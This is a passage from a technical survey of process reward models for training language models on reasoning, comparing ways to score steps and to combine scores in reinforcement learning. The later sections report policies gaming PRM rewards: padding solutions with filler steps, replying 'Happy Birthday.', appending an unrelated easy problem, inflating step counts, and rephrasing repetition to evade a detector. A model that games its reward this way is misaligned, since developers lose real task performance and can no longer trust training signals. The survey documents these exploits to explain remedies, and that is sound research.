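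Sampling takes a lot of computation. With 8 completions per step, a 15-step solution needs 120 extra completions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates that building a process reward model (PRM) this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training a model to judge whole solutions.

A developer who only wants to find the first error in a wrong solution can use a search that needs fewer completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, which first tests the middle of the solution by sampling completions from that point. If any succeed, it looks for the error in the later half, and if none do, it looks in the earlier half. Four such tests are enough for 15 steps, so the search takes 32 completions instead of 120. But it gives no values for the other steps, and one misleading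 test can send it to the wrong half.

### How noisy the estimates are

With N completions and a true value of p, the standard error of a soft label is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

For a value of 0.5 and eight completions, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 0.25. A progress of 0.3, like that of the key idea in the odd-number solution, is only slightly larger than this error. At a value of 0.5, a step that changed nothing would appear to gain at least 0.3 about one time in ten, and to lose at least 0.3 equally often.

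The developer would need 23 completions per step, or 345 for the whole solution, for a progress of 0.3 to be two standard errors from zero. For a progress of 0.1, the developer would need 200 per step, or 3,000 in total.

Neighbouring steps also share an estimate, so if the completer happens to do well after line 2, line 2 gets too much credit and line 3 gets too little. The two errors cancel in the total, as the previous section showed, but the scores for the two lines are still wrong.

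Training a PRM on many thousands of labels averages out much of this random noise, but not the errors that the completer makes consistently. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that PRMs trained on sampled labels did worse than PRMs trained on human labels or a language model's judgments. It attributes this to the completer, which can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps.

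To fix this, they kept a solution only if the sampled labels and a language model judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40 percent of the 860,000 samples. They tested the resulting PRM on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues), a set of 3,400 solutions, mostly to competition and Olympiad problems, in which experts had marked the earliest error. The PRM did much better than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs differed little when they had to pick the best of several solutions.

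Some of the gap on ProcessBench arises because the benchmark tests whether a step is correct, while sampled labels estimate the step's value. Sampling more completions per step would reduce noise in the labels but would not make them agree with the experts.

Sampled labels can still help train a policy. Wang and colleagues used their process reward model to train Mistral-7B. Its accuracy rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. When they used a reward model that judged whole solutions instead, Mistral-7B reached 81.8 percent on GSM8K and 31.3 percent on MATH.

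But after this training, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions was less accurate than taking the most common answer. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.3 to 41.1 percent with the PRM, and from 35.1 to 42.3 percent with the most common answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy. Updating it would have required labelling new solutions, with another round of completions for every step.

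### Step scores from outcome labels

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that updates its PRM throughout training without step labels. PRIME uses a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*.

The method starts with two copies of one language model. One copy, the reference π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π_φ, learns to give correct solutions more probability than the reference does, and incorrect solutions less. The score of a complete solution y is

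r(y) = β log (π_φ(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where β is a constant, 0.05 in PRIME. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−r(y)) turns the score into a predicted probability that the solution is correct, and training adjusts π_φ to make these predictions match the outcome labels.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so r(y) splits into one term for each token:

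r(t) = β log (π_φ(token t given the text before it) ÷ π_ref(token t given the text before it))

The score of a step is the sum of its token scores, which are individually small. A predicted 90 percent chance of correctness requires a total of about 2.2. A 500-token solution reaches that total if π_φ gives each token a probability about 9 percent higher than the reference does.

Yuan and colleagues show that these sums behave like values. Let q(t) be the sum of the scores up to some point in the solution. Then

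q(t) = β log (average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's continuations from that point)

The proof starts from the definition of r(y), which makes e^(r(y)/β) equal to π_φ(y) ÷ π_ref(y). Averaging this ratio over the reference's continuations weights each continuation by its probability under π_ref, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. The continuations' probabilities under π_φ remain and add up to 1. This leaves the ratio for the partial solution alone, and β times its logarithm is q(t).

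The average gives extra weight to the best continuations, and a smaller β increases that weight. When β is very large, the result approaches the ordinary average, which a soft label estimates. When β is very small, it approaches the best possible score, which a hard label estimates. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between these two may be more accurate than either.

The equation doesn't guarantee that the step scores are accurate. It holds for any two language models, even if π_φ has learned nothing, because it averages π_φ's own score and not the true outcome. The step scores are only as accurate as π_φ's score is on solutions the reference model might write. Training compares only the total scores with outcome labels, and only for solutions that the policy produced.

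The scores were still useful in practice. Yuan and colleagues trained PRMs on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. These PRMs chose among solutions better than the team's reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, with less than 1/38 as much training data. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not improve them further.

### How PRIME trains a policy

PRIME begins with the policy, the PRM and the reference as identical copies, so every step score is zero. Each round then has four parts:

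1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the answers or runs unit tests.
2. PRIME discards problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM scores every token and trains on the outcome labels of the remaining solutions.
4. The policy update combines two advantages, one from the outcome rewards and one from the token scores. Each token gets credit for its own score and for all the later ones. In both cases PRIME subtracts a baseline computed from the other solutions to the same problem.

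Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B after brief training on worked solutions. The table shows percent accuracy after the same number of updates, with an average over seven mathematics and programming benchmarks.

| Model | Updates | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 66.2 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Outcome rewards only | 240 | 73.2 | 20.0 | 36.9 |
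| PRIME | 240 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 79.2 | 26.7 | 43.9 |

PRIME took 40 percent as many updates as the outcome-only run to reach the same training reward. Each update took 28 percent longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time. In a longer comparison of 800 updates, PRIME kept a 3.7 percent advantage.

Updating the PRM was important. Cui and colleagues also tried training a PRM on 500,000 additional samples beforehand and then keeping it fixed. At first it accurately distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed. PRMs that trained on the policy's latest solutions became more accurate. The best results came from a PRM that began as a plain copy of the starting model.

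It is less clear that the benefit comes from judging individual steps. Cui and colleagues compared two uses of the same PRM. Writing R for the outcome reward, q(before) for the sum of the scores before a token and q(end) for the sum over the whole solution, the advantages of the token are

as a baseline: R − q(before)

as a reward: R + q(end) − q(before)

The reward version did much better. The formulas differ only in q(end), the PRM's score for the whole solution, which is the same for every token. Finer credit assignment therefore cannot explain the gain in this comparison. q(end) more likely acts as an additional, graded outcome reward, which can rank two correct solutions when answer matching gives both a 1.

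*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents. Its method trains on pairs of attempts at the same task and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between their total step scores, so it requires only a label for which attempt was better. PRIME rewards code by the fraction of tests it passes, so the paper is slightly too strict when it describes PRIME as applicable only to right-or-wrong outcomes.

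### The log-ratio as an advantage

PRIME trains π_φ specifically to produce scores. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (June 2026), Oh and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning already provides a pair of models suitable for scoring: the trained policy and the reference model it started from.

Their result assumes that training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the reference. The policy π* that does this perfectly satisfies

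π*(a given s) = π_ref(a given s) × e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

so that a better action gains more probability relative to the reference. V(s) takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

β log (π*(a given s) ÷ π_ref(a given s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage. It averages over what might happen after an action, so the equation still holds when an agent's tools reply unpredictably. The older interpretation of the log-ratio as a reward fails in that case, because the values before and after an action no longer cancel.

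This advantage differs slightly from the progress of the previous section because its Q and V include the penalties for future drift. Progress also averages zero over the measuring model's own next steps, whereas the average of this log-ratio over the trained policy's steps is zero only if the policy has not moved from the reference, and positive otherwise.

The proof also requires the exact optimal policy and the true reference policy. Many current algorithms clip each update instead of penalizing drift. Oh and colleagues extend the result to these algorithms by showing that a policy stays close to the reference if its probability ratios to the reference stay within a narrow range. But clipping usually limits how much the policy changes from its previous version, and small changes can add up over hundreds of updates. Staying close to the reference also does not make a policy optimal.

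Oh and colleagues tested the score by using it to evaluate finished attempts, not to train a policy. On four agent benchmarks, they generated eight attempts at each task and kept the one with the highest score. With Gemma4-4B, this gave an average success rate of 38.8 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for an average attempt and 45.4 percent for always choosing the best attempt. With Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 62.1, 54.7 and 67.5 percent. For both models, choosing by the score gave a higher average than choosing with a trained PRM of either of two sizes. These results used the best way of combining token scores for each task, but Oh and colleagues report that a single fixed rule also beat the other methods.

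The score was less effective at predicting which customer-service conversations would succeed. It did better than a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge with three of four models on airline tasks, but the judge did better with three of four on retail tasks.

Using the wrong reference can make the score much less useful. Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzle game Sokoban, where they knew the true reference, and used the score to choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. With the true reference, they selected a successful attempt for all 64 test puzzles. When they substituted the model's earlier base version, choosing by score beat choosing at random by only 4.1 percentage points. The main tests on public models also had to use substitutes, because the developers had not released the intermediate versions. Those models' training may also have rewarded style and helpfulness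 along with success, in which case the log-ratio would reflect all three.

### How much a step points to the answer

The contrastive method of Lee and colleagues, from April 2026, also uses probabilities, but of the answer rather than the step. It scores a step by the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer minus the average rise for several wrong answers.

Suppose the key idea in the odd-number solution raises the probability of "2,500" from 0.1 to 0.4 and halves the probability of each wrong answer. The correct answer contributes log 4, or 1.39, and the wrong answers contribute −log 0.5, or 0.69, for a total of 2.08. Subtracting the log change for the wrong answers removes credit for steps that only make a number more likely to come next. For example, the line "So the total is" might raise the probability of every candidate answer by the same factor, in which case it would score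 zero.

Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per problem. They sampled these from the model, but for problems that were too easy for it, they created some by changing an operator or a sign. They also averaged the score over several prompts. The model never has to finish a solution, because it only computes the probabilities of the candidate answers. Labelling took 84 percent less time and generated 98 percent fewer tokens than it did with eight completions per step.

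The score measures how strongly the model would favour the correct answer if it had to answer immediately, while progress measures the chance of success after further work. A good plan may raise that chance without yet indicating the answer, and Lee and colleagues found the scores noisy for early steps. Using a sampled value for the first step and the contrastive score for the rest raised the PRMBench result from 58.8 to 60.7 and still saved 70 percent of the time.

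Their theoretical justification is weaker than their results. They present the score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A divergence can never be negative, but their scores ranged from about −3 to 3, so the approximation cannot hold for harmful steps. The method also requires a known answer and, like progress, rewards lucky guesses.

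### A language model as judge

A language model can also judge steps. Without a rubric, a developer might ask it to find the first error. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of label with sampled values. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on reducing noise in sampled labels, describes labelling by a large model as a way to distil its ability to detect errors into a smaller PRM. The smaller model will also tend to miss the same errors as the larger one.

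A rubric lists what the judge should look for. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used one to train models that answer medical questions using a search tool. Each step is a turn in which the model reasons and then either searches or answers. The rubric's criteria follow five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

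The researchers worked with clinicians on 26 initial criteria and tested them on 300 solutions. Software merged criteria that gave nearly the same verdicts, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed those that nearly all solutions passed or nearly all failed. A medical expert edited the 15 that remained.

During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite marks each relevant criterion as met or unmet. For example, it judges an opening turn on the criteria about asking, and a turn that follows a search on those about appraising and applying evidence. *FaithMed* combines the marks into one score for the turn, compares this score with those of other turns in similar situations, and adds the result, weighted by 0.05, to the group advantage for the final answer.

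The table gives the average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks, in percent, for models that went straight to reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Final answer and rubric, one rubric score per solution | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Final answer and rubric, one rubric score per step | 47.8 | 61.2 |

The last two rows share a reward source but differ in granularity, so comparing them helps show the effect of scoring individual steps. Compared with rewarding the final answer alone, adding one rubric score for the whole solution gained almost nothing, while adding step scores gained 6.8 and 4.7 points. The gains from step scores were only 1.1 and 2.1 points for models first trained on another model's worked solutions.

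The models also met more of the criteria after training. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, since they had trained on those same criteria and could have learned to meet them without reasoning better.

The judge estimates how well a step follows the criteria, not how much it helps. It receives the current turn and the latest search results, but not the correct answer. A careful, well-cited turn that leads towards the wrong diagnosis could therefore score highly. For each training update, the judge must also score every turn in 256 solutions, eight for each of 32 questions.

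### A teacher's token probabilities

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes a solution and a stronger model, the teacher, computes how probable it would have found each token. The reward for a token is

log (π_teacher(token given the text before it) ÷ π_policy(token given the text before it))

The reward is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the policy did, and negative when it assigns a lower one. Scoring takes only one pass of the teacher over each solution and doesn't require the correct answer. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and in the simplest version both models must divide text into the same tokens.

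This reward measures agreement with the teacher. Suppose the policy gives the pairing idea in the odd-number solution a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.1 because it usually uses the formula 50² = 2,500. The step scores log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, even though it raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The false total of 5,000 would probably score much lower, since a strong teacher would rarely write it. The reward therefore penalises errors and harmless differences of method in the same way.

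The average reward over the policy's own choices is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the policy's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on this reward alone therefore pushes the policy to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes, and provides no incentive to surpass it.

Agreement and advantage coincide only when the teacher is the perfect result of training the current policy with a drift penalty. In that case, the equation in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* applies, and the reward is the optimal advantage divided by β. A separately trained teacher also differs from the policy in wording and method, and the log-ratio includes those differences.

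### The methods compared

| Source of the score | Quantity estimated | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (PRM800K) | Correctness, up to the first error | Skilled labour for every step | Labels may not suit another model's writing |
| Sampled completions (Math-Shepherd) | Value for the completer | 120 completions for 15 steps | Sampling noise, and credit for errors that the completer repairs |
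| Log-ratio trained on outcomes (PRIME) | Change in a weighted average of the PRM's own score | A second model to train, with 28 percent more time per update | Outcome labels do not check how the total divides among steps |
| Log-ratio of a trained policy to its reference | Optimal advantage for the reward used in training | Reading the text with two existing models | The policy is not optimal, or the reference is the wrong one |
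| Contrastive information | Shift towards the known answer and away from wrong ones | 16 percent of the time that sampling takes | Noisy early steps, and credit for guesses |
| Language model judge (FaithMed) | Agreement with written criteria | A judgement of every step during training | The judge's mistakes, and steps that satisfy the criteria without helping |
| Teacher's token probabilities | Agreement with the teacher | One reading of each solution by the teacher | Penalties for good steps that the teacher would not take |

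## How step scores enter training, and how models exploit them

Training with a PRM that scores steps well can still produce a bad policy if the developer combines the scores badly. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a solution scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and the third step is wrong. The simplest ways to turn these scores into a reward are to add them, average them or take the lowest. The table shows the reward each rule gives for this solution, for the same solution with ten harmless extra steps that score 0.9 each, and for the first step alone.

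| Rule | Four steps | Ten extra steps | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can raise it a lot by padding its solution with extra steps. Padding also raises an average, because the extra steps dilute any mistake. It doesn't raise the minimum, but a policy can lift that from 0.1 to 0.9 by writing one safe step and stopping. Policies have learned all three exploits in training.

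### Summing the scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for a correct answer plus the sum of the solution's PRM scores. The PRM had been trained on hard labels based on eight completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*. The policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9 to 30.6 percent with training on the answer reward alone. With the PRM scores added, it was 11.2 percent after one pass through the data and fell further in later passes.

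The policy had learned to write a great many short steps that did nothing. By the end of one solution the steps were single words such as "ready" and "nothing". The PRM gave these low scores, between 0.1 and 0.2, but any positive score adds to a sum. The solution collected 146 points in total, when a correct answer was worth 5. (Summed progress resists this kind of padding, because the intermediate values cancel.)

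A fixed penalty for each step, or dividing the reward by the solution's length, seems an obvious remedy. Gao and colleagues tried both on solutions that they had padded artificially, and found that some padded versions still earned more than the original correct solution. They proposed two other repairs. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

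reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, the four steps in the example receive rewards of 0, 0, −0.7 and 0. Ten more steps scored 0.9 would add nothing, so the policy can improve its reward only by avoiding low-scoring steps.

The second repair, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, which is the reverse of progress. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the answer reward. In the example, the PRM therefore contributes 0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.

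The step just before the mistake gets the largest reward, but Gao and colleagues' training doesn't credit it with that reward alone. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Here the sums are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so every step except the last is credited with its own score, and later steps can't change it. PPO also subtracts the reward expected at that point, so a step becomes more likely if it scores better than the policy's usual next step. If the PRM predicts value, the result is close to the combined reward of Setlur and colleagues. Ordinary progress, credited this way, would add nothing to the outcome reward.

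Delta still leaves one incentive to pad, because an extra high-scoring step earns credit that the final answer does not. Training stayed stable anyway. Accuracy on MATH was 30.6 percent with the answer reward alone, 30.3 with clipping, 30.7 with Delta and 31.4 with both. The fixes therefore prevented the damage, but the PRM added at most 0.8 points.

### Taking the lowest score

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) present PURE, a method that uses the minimum step score. They point out that developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions usually rank each one by its lowest step score, and argue that training should maximise the same quantity.

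PURE gives the lowest-scoring step's score as credit to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the first three each get 0.1 and the fourth gets 0. Summing the scores from each step onwards would instead give 2.7, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.8, so the mistake in the third step would get more credit than the correct fourth step.

To implement the rule, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's score r(i) by a weight:

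weight of step i = e^(−r(i)/T) ÷ (sum of e^(−r(j)/T) over all steps j)

T is a constant, here set to 0.1. Low scores get nearly all the weight. In the example, the mistake has a weight of 0.998, and the weighted scores add up to 0.101. Adding ten steps that each score 0.9 raises the total only to 0.104, so padding adds almost nothing under this approximation. The developer can then pass the weighted scores to an ordinary training program that sums them.

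The PURE experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 8,000 MATH problems and a PRM trained on PRM800K. When step scores were simply summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent by update 80.

The PRM scored steps that planned a solution higher than steps that carried it out, and summing the scores widened the difference. The policy therefore learned to plan without calculating. One solution listed seven stages for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated a value.

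With the minimum rule, training on PRM scores alone raised the average to 49.3 percent, about the same as the 48.3 percent from training on checked answers. It needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The best result, 53.3 percent, came from PRM scores on every problem plus answer checks on a tenth of them.

Most of that last lead comes from AMC 2023, a benchmark of 40 competition problems. Training with the combined reward led to 33 correct answers on it, and training with either of the other two rewards led to 24. Without AMC 2023, the lead over checked answers shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6. The result is more convincing for the other two models, where the combined reward led by 3.8 and 2.7 points and those leads didn't depend on AMC 2023.

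These figures are for the best saved version of each model, but every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy dropped sharply at update 270 while the PRM reward kept rising. The policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores each line without using the text that follows, so it doesn't penalize a harmless first line for the missing solution. In a one-line reply, that line's score is also the lowest score. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

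But answer checks did not prevent another collapse when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. For some time, only the policy's wrong solutions had been long and repetitive, which did little harm. At update 361, the policy produced its first long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers. The answer check gave them full reward, and within five updates the policy had collapsed into endless repetition.

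One attempted fix withheld the answer reward from solutions that a simple program identified as repetitive. The policy then learned to repeat itself in different words, which the program could not detect. The PRM might have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained no similar examples. The minimum rule did not help, because repeating a correct line does not lower the minimum score.

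### Averages and the number of steps

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of using the same PRM. The PRM explains its judgement of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. It learned from the judgements of a larger model, which checked each solution 16 times without knowing the answer. A majority vote across these checks decided each step's label.

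The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO after some training on worked solutions. The table gives its average accuracy on MATH500 and the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

| Method | How it uses the PRM | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective advantage | Advantage from the verdict, kept only for steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0 |
| Global step reward | 0.8 × advantage from the verdict + 0.2 × advantage from the step marks | 41.2 |
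| Verdict only | Reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no | 41.1 |
| Step average | 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × fraction of steps marked correct | Lowest of the four |

The step average did worst because of step inflation, in which the policy splits simple operations into many small steps. If a failed solution has four steps and one is wrong, three quarters of its steps are correct and its reward is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 39, the fraction rises to 39/40 and the reward to 0.39, although the mathematics is the same.

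Rahman and colleagues show a policy's solutions to one problem, about divisibility in different number bases, at two points in training. The solution took 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 steps after 270. The later solution had separate steps for remarks such as "The notation 17_b represents a number in base b". Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70.

The global step reward instead encouraged solutions with fewer steps. It gives each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in its solution, then standardises these rewards across all the steps in the group. Suppose a group has four correct solutions, three with ten steps each and one with a single step. Each step in the long solutions earns 0.1, and the single step earns 1. The mean over all 31 steps is 0.129 and the standard deviation is 0.159, so the single step gets an advantage of 5.5 and each of the others gets −0.18. The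 method then adds the advantages of all later steps to each step's own, so the first step of a ten-step solution gets −1.8, even though it is correct.

Without a penalty to discourage this, the policy collapsed to single-step solutions. Cheng and colleagues had encountered a similar problem in an early version of PURE, which subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions once for every step. Solutions with more steps lost more, so the policy stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps. They fixed this by subtracting a baseline for every token instead. In both cases, the policy could change the number of steps by changing its formatting, without changing its reasoning.

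Using only the verdict avoids counting steps, but the policy exploited this too. It attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem it could solve. In one example, it gave a wrong answer to a question about walking speed, then did an easy matrix multiplication. The PRM judged the multiplication and gave the response full marks. Training rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy fell almost to zero.

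Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer and ended there. With that rule, training on the verdict alone gave an average of 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for training on known answers. The step judgements may still have contributed, because the PRM generated them before its verdict.

### Selective advantage

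Selective advantage uses the step marks to decide which parts of a solution the verdict should affect. It starts with the ordinary group advantage A, computed from the verdicts, and gives each token in a step

- A, if A is zero or positive and the PRM marked the step correct
- A, if A is negative and the PRM marked the step incorrect
- 0 in every other case.

In the pencil problem, GRPO gave both lines of the failed solution "5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 53" an advantage of −0.58. Selective advantage changes the correct first line's advantage to 0 and leaves the second line's at −0.58. The lucky solution "5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 17 = 43" might receive a positive advantage for its correct answer, but if the PRM marked both lines incorrect, selective advantage would keep them from becoming more likely.

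A step mark can only cancel an advantage, so a policy cannot earn extra reward for correct steps, as it can when step scores are summed. It can still benefit when the PRM misses errors. If the PRM marks every step of a failed solution correct, every advantage becomes zero and the policy is not penalised for the failure. Rahman and colleagues found that their PRM missed more errors in long solutions. Unless they penalised the number of steps, the policy's solutions kept getting longer.

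The three-point lead of selective advantage is uncertain, because evaluating the verdict-only method differently changed its average by more than that. In the paper's main results, which use a single greedy answer to each problem, the verdict-only method scored 85.4, 30.0 and 20.0 percent on the same three benchmarks. Its average of 45.1 is four points above its figure in the comparison and higher than the 44.0 for selective advantage. The poor result for the step average is easier to believe, because the growing number of steps explains it.

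### Penalising from the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use even less of the PRM's output. Their method, VPPO, checks each solution's final answer and uses the PRM only when that answer is wrong, to find the first mistake. They argue that there is no clear standard for what a step's score should be, but that experts can agree on where a solution first goes wrong, so benchmarks such as ProcessBench can test how well a PRM finds that point.

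VPPO gives each token one of three scores:

- 1, if the final answer is correct
- 0.5, if the final answer is wrong but the token comes before the first error
- 0, if the final answer is wrong and the token belongs to the first error or anything after it.

The token's advantage is this score minus the group's mean, which is found by averaging the token scores within each solution and then averaging those results across the group. The difference is not divided by the standard deviation.

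Suppose that four solutions all fail, each with its first error halfway through. Tokens before the error score 0.5 and the rest score 0, so the mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the tokens before the error +0.25 and the rest −0.25. GRPO with answer rewards would learn nothing from this group. If one of the four succeeds and scores 1 throughout, the mean rises to 0.44. The successful solution then gets +0.56, and the failed ones get +0.06 before the error and −0.44 after it.

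But if three of the four succeed, the mean is 0.81, and even the correct first half of the failed solution gets −0.31. Liu and colleagues replaced such negative values with zero for the most capable of their three models, but found that the two weaker models did better without this change.

Failed solutions often start well. Among 3,000 failed solutions from training, 88 percent had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct beginning made up 34 percent of the steps on average. For eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 complete attempts failed, but the model found the correct answer when it continued from the correct beginning of one of them. For one other problem, a complete attempt succeeded but every continuation failed. The comparison favours the continuations because the model made 32 new attempts from each beginning, so a problem with 32 failed attempts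 could get up to about a thousand new ones.

VPPO treats the first step with a PRM score below 0.8 as the first error. On the ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, this threshold found the exact step 63 percent of the time. It placed the error too early in 25 percent of cases, too late in 7 percent, and found no error in the remaining 5 percent. VPPO rewards a mistake only when the error is placed too late. When it is placed too early, some correct steps get no credit, and when the PRM finds no error, the solution gets no reward.

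The first version of VPPO also produced step inflation. If a long step contains an error near its end, the whole step scores 0. By splitting the step, the policy can move most of the text into correct steps that score 0.5. Liu and colleagues therefore withheld the 0.5 from the end of the correct beginning, over as many tokens as the question contains. The extra steps usually fall within this part and receive no reward, so the policy wrote far fewer of them.

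Even with this repair, steps can be rewarded without being useful. A valid restatement at the start of a failed solution still scores 0.5, the same as the key idea. A policy could in principle lengthen its openings to collect more of this reward, although a correct answer always scores higher.

The table compares average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The blended method, from earlier work, adds the average PRM score to the answer reward, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

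| Model | Answers only (GRPO) | Blended with average PRM score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over answer rewards and used about 10 percent more computing time per update. The blended method lost accuracy with every model, which agrees with the result for step averages in *ScalePRM*. VPPO also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points over GRPO, which is consistent with it preserving promising approaches that happened to fail.

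### Filtering and centring

A developer can also keep PRM scores out of the reward and use them to choose the training data. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye et al., 2025) introduced PROF, which filters out solutions where the PRM's assessment conflicts with the answer check. It might, for example, discard a wrong answer that follows a series of highly rated steps. The policy cannot raise its reward by padding solutions, because the reward does not include PRM scores. But if the PRM favours some style of writing, that bias would still affect which solutions remain, and therefore what the policy learns.

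Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the solutions but adjust their PRM scores. Their method, PROGRS, first combines the step scores into one process score S for each solution. It averages them over groups of three neighbouring steps and lowers the result where the scores fluctuate. The solution's advantage is then

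group advantage from the answers + λ × adjusted score

where λ is a weight. For a correct solution, the adjusted score is simply S. For an incorrect one, it is S minus the average S of the incorrect solutions in the group. The researchers call this centring.

In one example, the problem asks for the maximum of a fraction with four variables. The policy assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4, but its argument was orderly and its process score was 0.736. Incorrect solutions to that problem had an average score of 0.643. Centring subtracted this average and left the solution with a score of 0.093, which gave it a small advantage over other wrong solutions but no large bonus for being well written.

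Rezaei Ravari and colleagues explain centring as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution, but they subtract it only from the incorrect ones. This widens the gap between right and wrong answers, which changes the average update and probably accounts for much of the benefit. One of their comparisons also suggests this. With four rollouts per problem, subtracting a common average from all solutions led to 63.8 percent accuracy on MATH500, while PROGRS reached 74.1 percent.

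The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, 8 rollouts | 68.4 | 48.8 | 12.3 |
| Answers only, 16 rollouts | 69.7 | 52.0 | 8.0 |
| PROGRS without centring, 8 rollouts | 67.8 | 54.0 | 8.3 |
| PROGRS, 8 rollouts | 74.9 | 59.0 | 10.7 |

On MATH500, the uncentred process score was no better than using answers alone, and centring added seven points. The AIME results are mixed, and with 30 problems and accuracy near 10 percent they are weak evidence. Results were also mixed for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. PROGRS with eight rollouts scored 81.5 percent on MATH500, compared with 77.3 for an answers-only run. The same answers-only run scored higher on AMC 2023, with 66.0 percent against 57.0, and slightly higher on both AIME tests.

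Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also compared PROGRS with the published results for PROF, which started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but trained it differently. PROGRS scored 1.6 points higher on MATH500 and 11 points higher on AMC 2023, but almost 8 points lower on Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics questions. These results are too mixed to show that either filtering or centring is better in general.

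Centring also leaves the PRM's adjusted scores to determine the whole update on the hardest problems, because the advantages from the answers are all zero when every solution in a group fails. The policy then becomes more likely to write whichever wrong solution the PRM scored highest. VPPO has a similar weakness, although its PRM is used only to locate the first error.

### Training on PRM scores alone

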